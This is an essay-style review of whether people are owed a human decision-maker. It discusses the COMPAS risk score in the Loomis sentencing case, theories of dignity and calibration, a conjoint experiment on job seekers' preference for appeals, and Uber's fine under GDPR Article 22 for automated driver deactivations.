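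The comparison is reasonable for a public formula, but a private company wrote COMPAS, the state corrections department chose it, and citizens could not read its rules. Even with a public formula, the legislators would have made their decision before they knew anything about Loomis. The Jotwell review cites a principle from the US Supreme Court case Morgan v. United States that the one who hears must be the one who decides. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need something like this principle, because without it role-reversibility shows only that citizens should make the rules, which software could then apply.

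Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. But that value may not always outweigh a machine's greater accuracy. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 100 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would wrongly imprison 60. Keeping the judges would then mean wrongly imprisoning 40 more people, and those people might prefer the program.

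Whether a defendant could choose the program over a human judge depends on who is owed the human judge. If only the defendant is, he should be able to waive one, just as Loomis gave up his trial. But if judging is something citizens do together, the public has an interest too. American federal courts treat juries this way, since a defendant can waive a jury only if the prosecutor and the judge agree.

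### Dignity and a judge who understands

The Jotwell review argues, partly on grounds of dignity, that courts owe people a chance to plead their case to a human judge who can understand, "on a visceral level", the boredom and violence of prison or the need that follows a loss of benefits. Software that listened and responded would not be enough, because it would still lack the experience of a human life.

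Experience makes it possible for a judge to empathize with a defendant, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. She may understand prison and still not care. She may have a long list of cases and give each defendant four minutes, or she may want him to suffer. If a defendant is owed empathy, he has a complaint against that judge too, and replacing software with her would not resolve it. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether people feel that a robot judge treats them fairly.

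In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) distinguish two ideas of dignity. Inherent dignity, which they trace to Immanuel Kant, is the worth that every human has and nobody can gain, lose or exchange. Dignity as recognition requires others to respect what is particular about each person. They think recognition explains why someone may object to being treated as a typical member of a group, even when the decision would not otherwise have gone in their favour. They also warn that courts and scholars have used dignity to support conflicting conclusions, so it is too abstract to determine by itself what a court must do.

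### The individual case and the exceptional one

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) offers a philosophical counterpart to Loomis's complaint about group data. Binns discusses "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Machine learning generalises from other cases however accurate it is, so Binns thinks only human judgment can provide individual justice. He also recognises that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as consistency, because two judges who each look closely at the merits may sentence similar people differently.

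Human judges also generalise. Horne inferred from Loomis's past failures under supervision that he would probably fail again, and experience with other offenders must have made that inference seem reasonable. If individual justice forbids all generalisation, no judge can provide it. A more modest requirement is that the decision-maker be able to respond to a fact the rule did not anticipate. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a judge who learns that a defendant volunteers or has dependents. Most of the data-driven tools they discuss accept only a fixed set of inputs and would ignore this. A language model could at least read a letter about it, so the modest requirement gives a much weaker reason to insist on a human.

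Their own proposal, a right to be an exception, depends less on who decides, because its duty applies to "a machine or machine-aided human". The decision-maker may not presume that a rule suits a particular person, however accurate the rule is on average. It must take care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the decision could do more harm.

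A person can be an exception because people like them are rare in the training data, because the model is too simple to capture the relevant pattern, or because the data omit the fact that distinguishes them from someone else. A tool may also have been trained on one population and applied to another, which is why the missing Wisconsin study mattered. Automated mistakes can be more persistent than human ones. One employer may overlook an applicant whom another would hire, but if every employer buys the same program, they may all overlook her.

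More facts about a person do not always improve a prediction. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical program that predicts what will happen to a patient by looking at similar past patients. If it compares people's weight in every year of their lives, it will find fewer close matches and have less evidence for its prediction. Some uncertainty also comes from events that have not happened yet. Even if a program knew everything about a newborn, its prediction that the child would commit murder could not justify confining the child for life.

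They therefore ask whether a prediction is certain enough to justify the harm. One way to put this into numbers is to let *p* be the probability that an offender will commit another crime if released. Imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended does harm *H*, and releasing someone who does reoffend does harm *B*. On the prediction alone, prison is the less harmful choice only if pB > (1 − p)H, which means:

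p > H / (H + B)

Suppose 60% of the people with a particular score reoffend. If imprisoning someone needlessly is as harmful as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold for imprisonment is 50%, and a court would imprison all of them, including the 40% who would not have reoffended. If needless imprisonment is twice as harmful, the threshold rises to about 67% and the court would release them all, even though the program is just as accurate.

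A machine could meet this standard if it estimated its own uncertainty well and recommended the milder outcome when the evidence was too weak. So the right to be an exception does not entitle anyone to a human judge, though in practice someone may have to find the facts that the program lacks. It does let defendants object without proving a mistake. Loomis was in prison, so he could never show that he would have stayed out of trouble on probation, but he could ask whether the court had enough evidence to treat him as a typical member of his group.

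American law already protects exceptions in its most serious cases. The US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), and in Miller v. Alabama (2012) it extended individualised sentencing to young people facing life without parole. As Cen and Raghavan recount, legislators had adopted mandatory sentences partly to make punishment more consistent. But these laws moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, who could choose charges that carried a fixed penalty, and defendants could see less of how that discretion was used. A sentencing program could also shift power to prosecutors if they still chose the charges.

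### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four justifications for one: human decisions are more accurate across the population, they let people participate and receive reasons, they are better reasoned and more tailored to the individual, and machine decisions harm third parties. He concludes that none supports a general right. He would use the technical limits of prediction to explain why machines should not make certain decisions.

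The Loomis case gives his scepticism some support, because it shows weaknesses of human judgment that a comparison with an ideal judge would hide. The judge explained the sentence, but his explanation did not make clear how much the COMPAS score had affected it. Although COMPAS's method was secret, nobody can directly inspect a judge's reasoning either. Loomis's main chance to participate was a hearing in which the judge did not believe his account of the shooting.

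Huq proposes that people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. A score is statistically calibrated if about 60% of the people it gives a 60% risk go on to reoffend. Huq would also require the machine to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. This right could have helped Loomis more than the warnings. The Wisconsin court required reports to mention the missing validation study, whereas under Huq's proposal a court might have excluded the score until the state had done the study.

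Calibration on its own would be a weak protection. If 40% of all defendants reoffend, a program that gives everyone a 40% risk is perfectly calibrated and says nothing about any of them. It can also leave groups with very different error rates. Imagine a program in which 60% of people rated high risk reoffend and 20% of those rated low risk do, in both of two groups of 1,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
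|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 33% | 11% |

The rating means the same thing in each group, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to receive a high one. The Broward County analysis criticized this kind of inequality. A court enforcing Huq's right would have to decide whether equality requires equal calibration or equal error rates, because a program usually cannot provide both when the groups reoffend at different rates. Improving the program would not settle that choice, and if the public should make it, people still need authority over the program before courts use it.

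Huq's argument is strongest against claims that human judges are more accurate, or that they always give people a real hearing. It is weaker against the argument from role-reversibility, because better calibration would not make the program a citizen. Someone who accepts Huq's conclusion must argue either that this kind of equality matters less than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think, or that public control of the program is enough to secure it.

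### A judge who only appears to decide

If a defendant is owed a human decision, a human presence is not enough. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between whether a person really has influence over a decision and whether she appears to. Applied to a court, their four combinations look like this:

| | A person influences the decision | Nobody influences the decision |
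|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | "Manifest humanity": a judge weighs a score and can reject it | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a judge reads out whatever sentence the program produces |
| **Nobody appears to** | "Faux automation": a clerk secretly writes the answers of a court's chatbot | "Full automation": a program openly issues fixed fines |

A skeuomorph is a feature kept from an older design after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. A person can become one, as in Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' example of a motor vehicle office clerk who turns someone away for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. Her presence suggests that a good argument might change the result, but she has no authority to make an exception.

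They accept that having a person deliver a decision can have benefits of its own. Many people think a doctor, not a robot, should deliver a fatal diagnosis, even if a machine made the prediction. A defendant might also prefer to hear a prison sentence from a person. But if the judge has no real influence over the sentence, the defendant loses a meaningful chance to contest it. His lawyer may spend the hearing describing his remorse to the judge when the sentence depends on an error in the program's data. Voters who see a judge on the bench also have less reason to ask whether they want software to sentence people.

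Unlike the clerk, Horne could reject the score, had heard from Loomis, and had reasons for a prison sentence that did not depend on COMPAS. The state supreme court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, relying mainly on his own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it would have been exactly the same without the score. He may well have been right, but people don't always know what influenced them, and at the original hearing he had named the risk assessment among his reasons. A judge who followed every score could have made the same statement and cited the same criminal history.

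The ruling has a serious weakness because the court's answer to the complaint about group data depends on the judge exercising discretion, which its safeguards do not ensure. A judge must explain the other factors behind a sentence, but could write that explanation after accepting the risk score. A judge can also read all five required warnings and still defer to the score.

A more informative safeguard would require judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the score. That order also worked best in Green and Chen's second experiment. If a judge then changed the sentence, the defendant would know how the score had affected it and could challenge that effect on appeal. If judges almost never changed a sentence, that would be good evidence that humans were deciding, but it would also leave the state very little reason to keep paying for the scores.

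## An experiment with job seekers on whether procedure is valued only for correcting errors

Many people who face automated decisions want a person to hear them, but it is hard to tell why. A job applicant who asks for a human to read her application may want the employer to take her seriously, or she may expect a human to notice that the software misread her CV. She may have both reasons and not know how much each matters.

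Psychologists have tried to separate these motives by giving people a say that cannot improve their outcome. Another method is to vary how often the decision-maker is wrong and see whether people want safeguards more when errors are more frequent.

### A say that comes too late

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley used the first method in 1990. Before students did a task, an experimenter set a goal for how much they had to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the goal, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest had no say. Students thought the procedure fairest when they spoke beforehand, as an instrumental theory would predict. But those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

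In a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. This is further evidence against the view that people value procedure only for correcting errors, though wanting some control is not quite the same as wanting respect.

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes an experiment on robot judges by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia. Participants read about a consumer refund, a bail decision and a prison sentence, and rated a human judge as fairer than an algorithmic one. The gap narrowed when the algorithm gave people a hearing or made its decisions easier to understand. But participants also tended to expect more accurate results from the human, so their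 ratings reflected expected accuracy as well as views about procedure.

The preference also depends on who the human is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention a study in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few black officers. In another study, students thought university admissions were fairer with an algorithm than with a human committee.

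### Eight choices between hiring systems

Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt removed some of the guesswork by telling participants how often each system was wrong. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through the survey platform Prolific. Three-quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. Each participant compared eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in six ways:

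- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants who pass the AI's screening, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions
- how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants: about 10%, 20% or 30% of the time
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out)
- whether a human will reconsider a rejection (an appeal)
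- whether the system has an independent bias audit

This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a choice to measure the effect of each. Systems that offered an appeal were no more likely than the others to be accurate or to have a human in charge, so the difference in how often participants chose the two kinds of system shows the average effect of offering an appeal. Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, so an appeal raised the probability that a system was chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

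Human involvement raised it by 0.272, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 0.285. The gap between these two effects is small enough to be due to chance. The opt-out raised it by 0.129, an explanation by 0.128 and the audit by 0.068. These figures combine how many people favoured a feature with how strongly they favoured it, so they do not show what a majority wanted.

The two kinds of human involvement had similar effects, 0.287 when the AI made suggestions and 0.257 when it screened applicants first. This is surprising on either account, because when the AI screens first, no human reads the applications it rejects, so nobody can correct those rejections or consider what the applicants wrote. Participants may have imagined themselves passing the screening, or they may have responded mainly to the words "human decides".

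### Why an appeal should matter more when errors are common

Suppose a system wrongly rejects a share *e* of qualified applicants, and appeals reverse a share *r* of those rejections. Appeals then correct the decision for a share *er* of all qualified applicants. If appeals reverse half the wrongful rejections, they correct the decision for 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and for 15 when it is 30%.

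Someone who wants an appeal only to correct errors should therefore want it much more at the higher error rate. If she wants it because the chance to answer a rejection shows respect for her, the rate should make little difference. Earlier studies of applicants usually kept performance constant, so they could not make this comparison.

A noisy experiment can miss a real effect, so finding no statistically significant change would not have shown that the error rate made little difference. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in a feature's effect would be too small to matter. They would call the effect stable only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay between −0.05 and +0.05.

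| Feature | Average effect on choice | Change in effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | 0.272 | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | Not shown |
| Appeal | 0.156 | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | 0.128 | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |

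The appeal provides the clearest test because it is a direct way to correct a wrongful rejection. Offering one raised the probability that participants would choose an option by about 0.15 at both the lowest and the highest error rates. Each 10-point cut in wrongful rejections raised that probability by about 0.14. By a rough calculation, if participants had valued an appeal only for the mistakes it corrected, and expected it to reverse half of them, its effect should have been about 0.07 at the lowest error rate and 0.21 at the highest.

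The view that people value procedure only for correcting errors does not fit the results even if participants expected appeals to fail nearly always. If they thought only 8% of wrongful rejections would be reversed, the effect would rise by about 0.02, which is barely consistent with the data. But the appeal would then be worth only about 0.03 at the highest error rate, a fifth of what the experiment found.

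The results for the opt-out and the audit are less informative, because participants did not know how accurate the human alternative to the AI would be, and a bias audit looks for errors that fall unequally on different groups, which may have little to do with the overall error rate. The bound is also loose for the audit. The audit's effect was 0.066 at the lowest error rate, so the effect could have grown by almost half and still passed. The appeal and the opt-out would have passed even with a bound of 0.03.

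The error-correction account predicts that human involvement matters more when a system makes more errors, but its effect was smallest at the highest error rate. The effect was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. This does not show that people care less about having a human when a system performs badly, because the fall appeared only at the highest rate and was not statistically significant when Wang and colleagues measured effects in odds instead of probabilities.

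The error rate is also harder to interpret when a human decides. Participants could reasonably have taken "wrongly rejects about 30% of qualified applicants" to describe the final decisions, after any corrections by the human. If they did, there would be no further corrections for them to value, and the large effect of human involvement would have to come from something else.

### Other reasons to want an appeal

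The experiment is evidence against the simple view that people value procedure only for correcting errors, but it does not show that participants wanted respect. They may have wanted an appeal because it gave them a second chance at the job. An applicant whom the system correctly rejected might still value an appeal as a way to get the job, hoping that a human would be more generous, and that hope need not depend on how often the system is wrong.

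An experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) suggests that people do value review partly for the chance of a better result. Participants imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan and chose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. How the review worked and how long it took mattered more to them than who did it. They wanted to take part in the review, but they also gave the chance of a better result as one reason a process was fair.

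Participants in the hiring experiment may also have expected appeals to work less well when the system made more errors. Suppose one employer's system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and another's wrongly rejects 30%, and participants expected appeals to reverse 60% of wrongful rejections at the first but only 20% at the second. They would then expect appeals to rescue 6 in every 100 qualified applicants at either employer, so even participants who cared only about correcting errors should value appeals equally at both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such doubts about appeals could explain the result. They also suggest that participants may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

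A follow-up could address both problems by telling people how often appeals succeed. If they still preferred a system with an appeal after learning that it never changed the result, a second chance could not explain the preference. The follow-up could also include a system with no wrongful rejections. The lowest rate in the experiment was 10%, so it shows that people still value appeals when errors are fairly uncommon, but not whether they would if there were none. Research on explanations suggests they might value appeals less. In a 2022 study by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but less as accuracy rose.

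The choices were hypothetical, and participants could not refuse both systems. The safeguards also had no drawbacks, whereas real appeals take time and may delay hiring for everyone else. None of the participants had just been rejected by the system they were judging. Actual rejection might increase the demand for a fair process, because earlier research found that procedure matters most to people who get a bad result.

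### When a human supervisor makes no difference

Human involvement had the largest effect of any safeguard in the hiring experiment, but an earlier experiment found that it had no effect. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which varied in whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human oversaw it, whether Kim could contest it, and whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday.

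Being able to contest the decision clearly made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made almost no difference to the ratings, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that it had no effect. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, oversight slightly reduced the impression that the process was consistent and unbiased.

The human had a much smaller role in this study than in the hiring experiment. A bank employee checked Kim's application only if the algorithm had low confidence in its decision. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the results differed, since their participants chose between systems in which a human or an AI made the decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, similarly distinguish a human who supervises the algorithm from one who takes its advice.

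Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested different degrees of human involvement by asking 1,598 people in the United States to rate procedures for ordering police searches, admitting pupils to a school and deciding where refugees should live. Each participant rated one of four procedures in all three settings.

| Procedure | Perceived fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm advises, and officials always do their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
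| Officials decide without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Officials usually follow the algorithm and sometimes do their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Having an official always examine the case raised perceived fairness by 0.56 points compared with full automation, while having one examine it only sometimes raised it by 0.20. The smaller difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Yurrita and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so their loan experiment could easily have missed an effect this small. The two results are therefore compatible if an occasional check makes a decision seem only slightly fairer.

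Showing participants the procedures side by side probably matters too. A job seeker who sees "AI decides alone" beside "human decides" will almost certainly notice the difference, but someone who reads only about Kim's automated loan may not think about the alternative. In an experiment by Rosanna Nagtegaal, people preferred a human working with an algorithm to a human alone for complex tasks only when each participant compared the two. Side-by-side presentation cannot explain Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results, though, because none of their participants compared procedures.

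People also judged the hiring systems as applicants, but judged the bank as observers of Kim's case. Participants in Bansak and Paulson's 2024 experiment, which varied both performance and whether a human or an algorithm decided, were observers too. They often preferred human decision-makers, so being an observer does not remove the preference, though its strength depended on performance and the kind of decision.

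When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for how accurate participants expected each procedure to be, most of the preference for a closely involved official over one working without an algorithm disappeared, but the dislike of full automation hardly changed. This is some evidence that people object to a machine deciding alone for reasons other than mistakes, though people who think a procedure is unfair may rate it as less accurate for that reason.

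Yurrita, Verma and colleagues found a similar mixture when they asked 223 people about a city's efforts to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. Human involvement seemed to affect perceived fairness by changing how participants judged ability, which is largely a matter of getting decisions right, and integrity, which is not.

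### Being able to object, and feeling heard

The loan experiment offered two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and provide new information, and the same system, which was sometimes fully automated, would reconsider the application. In the other, a human who had not taken part before would make a fresh decision using the original information. Participants thought both procedures fairer than one with no appeal, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. If an appeal needs a human to seem fair, the second should have had a clear advantage. The result fits the weaker dignity argument, which holds that software could be enough if it let people object and responded to their objections.

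The only sign that participants preferred the human reviewer was that they thought that appeal more ethical. This came from one of many unplanned comparisons, so it may be due to chance. An earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues also found that none of the appeals it tested increased perceived fairness. The design of the appeal, or the decision being appealed, may matter more than whether an appeal exists.

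Participants thought Kim had little voice under either appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to provide new information and −0.65 with a new human decision-maker. With the two appeals, they rated Kim's influence over the outcome even lower, at −1.21 and −1.30. They could see that the decision was open to correction and still doubt that Kim would have much say in it.

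When asked what would make the process fairer, 47 of the 267 participants suggested some way for applicants to discuss or negotiate the decision with a human. The same number praised the speed of a process without humans. A bank could make quick automated decisions and offer a conversation only to those who ask for one. This would satisfy both groups better than having an employee glance at uncertain cases.

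### What attitudes can prove

Research on attitudes cannot establish by itself what institutions owe people. This is easiest to see when an institution deliberately creates a false impression.

Two employers might each offer rejected applicants a ten-minute call with a recruiter. One employer's recruiter can reopen an application if she hears something new, while the other's listens sympathetically, takes notes and deletes them when the call ends. If applicants can't tell the difference, they will probably rate both employers the same. The second might even get higher ratings if it used the money it saved by never reopening applications to hire friendlier recruiters, but its calls would still be sham hearings.

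Participants in the hiring experiment knew whether an appeal was available, but not whether the reviewer had the time or authority to change anything. The experiment therefore could not distinguish employers that take appeals seriously from those that advertise an appeal and reject every one. Both could gain the same advantage with applicants, at least until people found out, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a hearing is fair.

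The sham hearing suggests that the desire to be heard is more than a desire for a pleasant feeling, though some people conclude otherwise. An applicant who learned that the recruiter had deleted the notes would probably feel insulted, perhaps more than if the employer had never called. She enjoyed the conversation because she believed that someone was considering what she said. If she had wanted only that feeling, she would have no complaint about how the employer produced it.

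A hearing that cannot change the outcome need not be a sham if the institution is honest about that. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, students who gave their opinions after the experimenter had set the goal still valued speaking. A company might similarly tell rejected applicants that the job has gone to someone else but that it would like to hear what went wrong, as long as it does not call the conversation an appeal.

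In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), people who might have to challenge decisions asked for help in understanding the decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible. They wanted more than a chance to talk, and an institution could not meet these needs just by teaching its staff to sound sympathetic.

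People's preferences can also be evidence of what respect requires, because respect depends partly on shared expectations. Refusing to shake someone's hand is an insult only where people expect handshakes. If most applicants see a refusal to hear their objections as a sign that they do not matter, an employer who knows this and refuses anyway shows disregard for them, whatever it intended. On this view, the job seekers' preference for an appeal at every error rate supports the procedural justification, and supports it more strongly if people still want an appeal when they know it is unlikely to help them.

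Other considerations can outweigh this evidence. A preference may come from prejudice, such as wanting a reviewer of one's own race, in which case employers have no duty to respect it. It may also rest on a factual mistake. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected officials and algorithms to be about equally accurate, although statistical models usually make better predictions. Telling people the error rates would correct that mistake, and this is one reason to give the hiring experiment more weight than surveys about AI in general.

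Low expectations create the opposite problem, because people who have only ever received automatic rejections may stop expecting an answer and so report little dissatisfaction when they get none. Even a finding that the job seekers placed no value on appeals would not have shown that employers could fairly abolish them. Duff and Waldron's argument for hearing a defendant would hold even if he did not expect a hearing.

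Using a system does not show that someone accepts it. On a five-point scale, the job seekers gave an average of 2.85 when asked whether employers using AI in hiring have the right to decide this way, but 3.24 when asked whether they would apply to such employers. About 8% doubted the employer's right and still intended to apply. People who need work may have little choice, so their applications are weak evidence of consent.

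The opt-out result is also relevant to consent. The option to request a human evaluation from the start was worth the same to participants whether or not a human was involved, even though it might seem pointless if a human already makes the final decision. Participants may have wanted to avoid the AI altogether, including its suggestions to the human. They may also have seen any extra option as a benefit, especially since it was free.

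Even a sincere and informed preference for a human does not settle how much accuracy to give up for one. In the hiring experiment, human involvement and a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections affected participants' choices almost equally. Participants would therefore have split roughly evenly between a human-led system that wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants and an AI that wrongly rejected 10%, if the two were otherwise alike. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the human-led system would wrongly reject 200 more than the AI. Some of those 200 might have chosen the human-led system anyway, but others would have preferred the AI and lost the chance of a job because other applicants wanted a human.

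## Uber's driver deactivations and the right to contest a decision before a person

Between 2018 and 2022, according to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software cut real drivers off from their work, whereas the job seekers in the hiring experiment only had to imagine software rejecting them. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which, unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, gives people a right to challenge certain automated decisions before a person.

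### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered Uber's automated decisions, the information it gave drivers and its transfers of their data outside the EU. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority led the investigation and the CNIL assisted. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information and €290 million in 2024 over the transfers. It decided the complaint about automated decisions last, on 17 August 2026.

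Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the Dutch authority's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, it permanently closed the account. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, the Reuters journalist Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found that no human had intervened in any of these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It added that Uber has since stopped both violations.

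Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that a human reviewed every such case before a permanent deactivation. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Uber also said, according to TechSpot, that drivers could appeal and that the policies in question are historical. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court had ruled on it by early October 2026.

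Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority also based the fine on the company's size. The trade publication PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%. The amount may still fall, since companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines.

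Uber maintains that drivers could appeal, but the authority found no human intervention because an appeal would have come too late. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 generally gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Losing access to paid work clearly counts as a similarly significant effect. Disputes are usually about the word "solely", because the right does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved.

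A company that does decide by software alone needs one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

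If a person is meaningfully involved before the decision is made, the ban on solely automated decisions doesn't apply. Otherwise, the company can decide automatically only under an exception, and offering a human appeal is then one of the conditions it must meet. Uber's appeals would not have made its suspensions lawful unless an exception also applied.

The contract exception is the obvious choice for a platform, but European regulators have read "necessary" strictly since their 2018 guidelines. Automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. Uber's defence makes this exception harder to use for permanent deactivations, because Uber says humans always reviewed them and so can hardly argue that automating them was necessary.

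None of these steps depends on how accurate the software is. Even if every driver Uber suspended had been cheating, the suspensions could still have broken Article 22. This fits the procedural justification better than the harm-reduction one, though legislators may also have chosen a general prohibition because they doubted that companies would measure their own errors honestly.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

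The French complaint concerned decisions that, according to the Dutch authority, Uber made without human involvement. A separate group of drivers had already gone to court in Amsterdam after Uber accused them of fraud and permanently closed their accounts. Uber said its staff had checked those decisions.

Uber's software, called ERAF, looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team in Kraków then had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021, relying mainly on Uber's description. The drivers therefore had no right to an explanation of an automated decision.

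The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers had received messages that did not specify what they had done wrong. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. It concluded that Uber had made these three decisions by software alone. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found real human intervention plausible enough.

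According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that the Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a temporary block and then reached a decision.

The two courts looked at the same arrangement, but the second court wanted proof that it worked. That seems right, since a rule requiring two employees to agree doesn't show that either of them considers the case. If the second employee knows what the first decided, she may just agree, as can happen when two people check a biometric match one after the other.

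Treating an interview as proof of human involvement has weaknesses too. An employee could interview a driver after already deciding to remove him, while a colleague who read the whole file carefully but never called anyone might be willing to overrule the software. Her involvement would be harder to prove, but Uber could keep other evidence, such as her written reasons and the number of fraud alerts she rejected. When a driver is accused of fraud, though, an interview also gives him a chance to explain his actions, since a location record shows that he took a longer route but not why.

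Regulators have been moving towards a similar test. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In March 2025 the Dutch authority consulted on a draft under which, PPC Land reports, reviewers should also use that authority when a case calls for it. This matters because the Kraków employees apparently had the power to reject an alert, but Uber could not show that they had used their own judgment.

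Uber had also refused to explain its system, arguing that fraudsters and competitors would exploit the information. The court replied that the GDPR's exception for trade secrets limits a person's right to a copy of her data, but does not cover information about automated decisions. Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary. Uber then failed to comply with the court's order. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that a court ordered Uber that October to pay two drivers, one in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

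The court ruled on two related cases the same day. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices in advance and calculates average ratings. The other was against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, and dealt partly with its "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" for each driver. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information across the three cases. Two years earlier, in a post about the first Ola judgment on the blog EU Law Analysis (2021), scholars had admitted that they once expected these parts of the GDPR to remain a dead letter.

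### When the score is the decision

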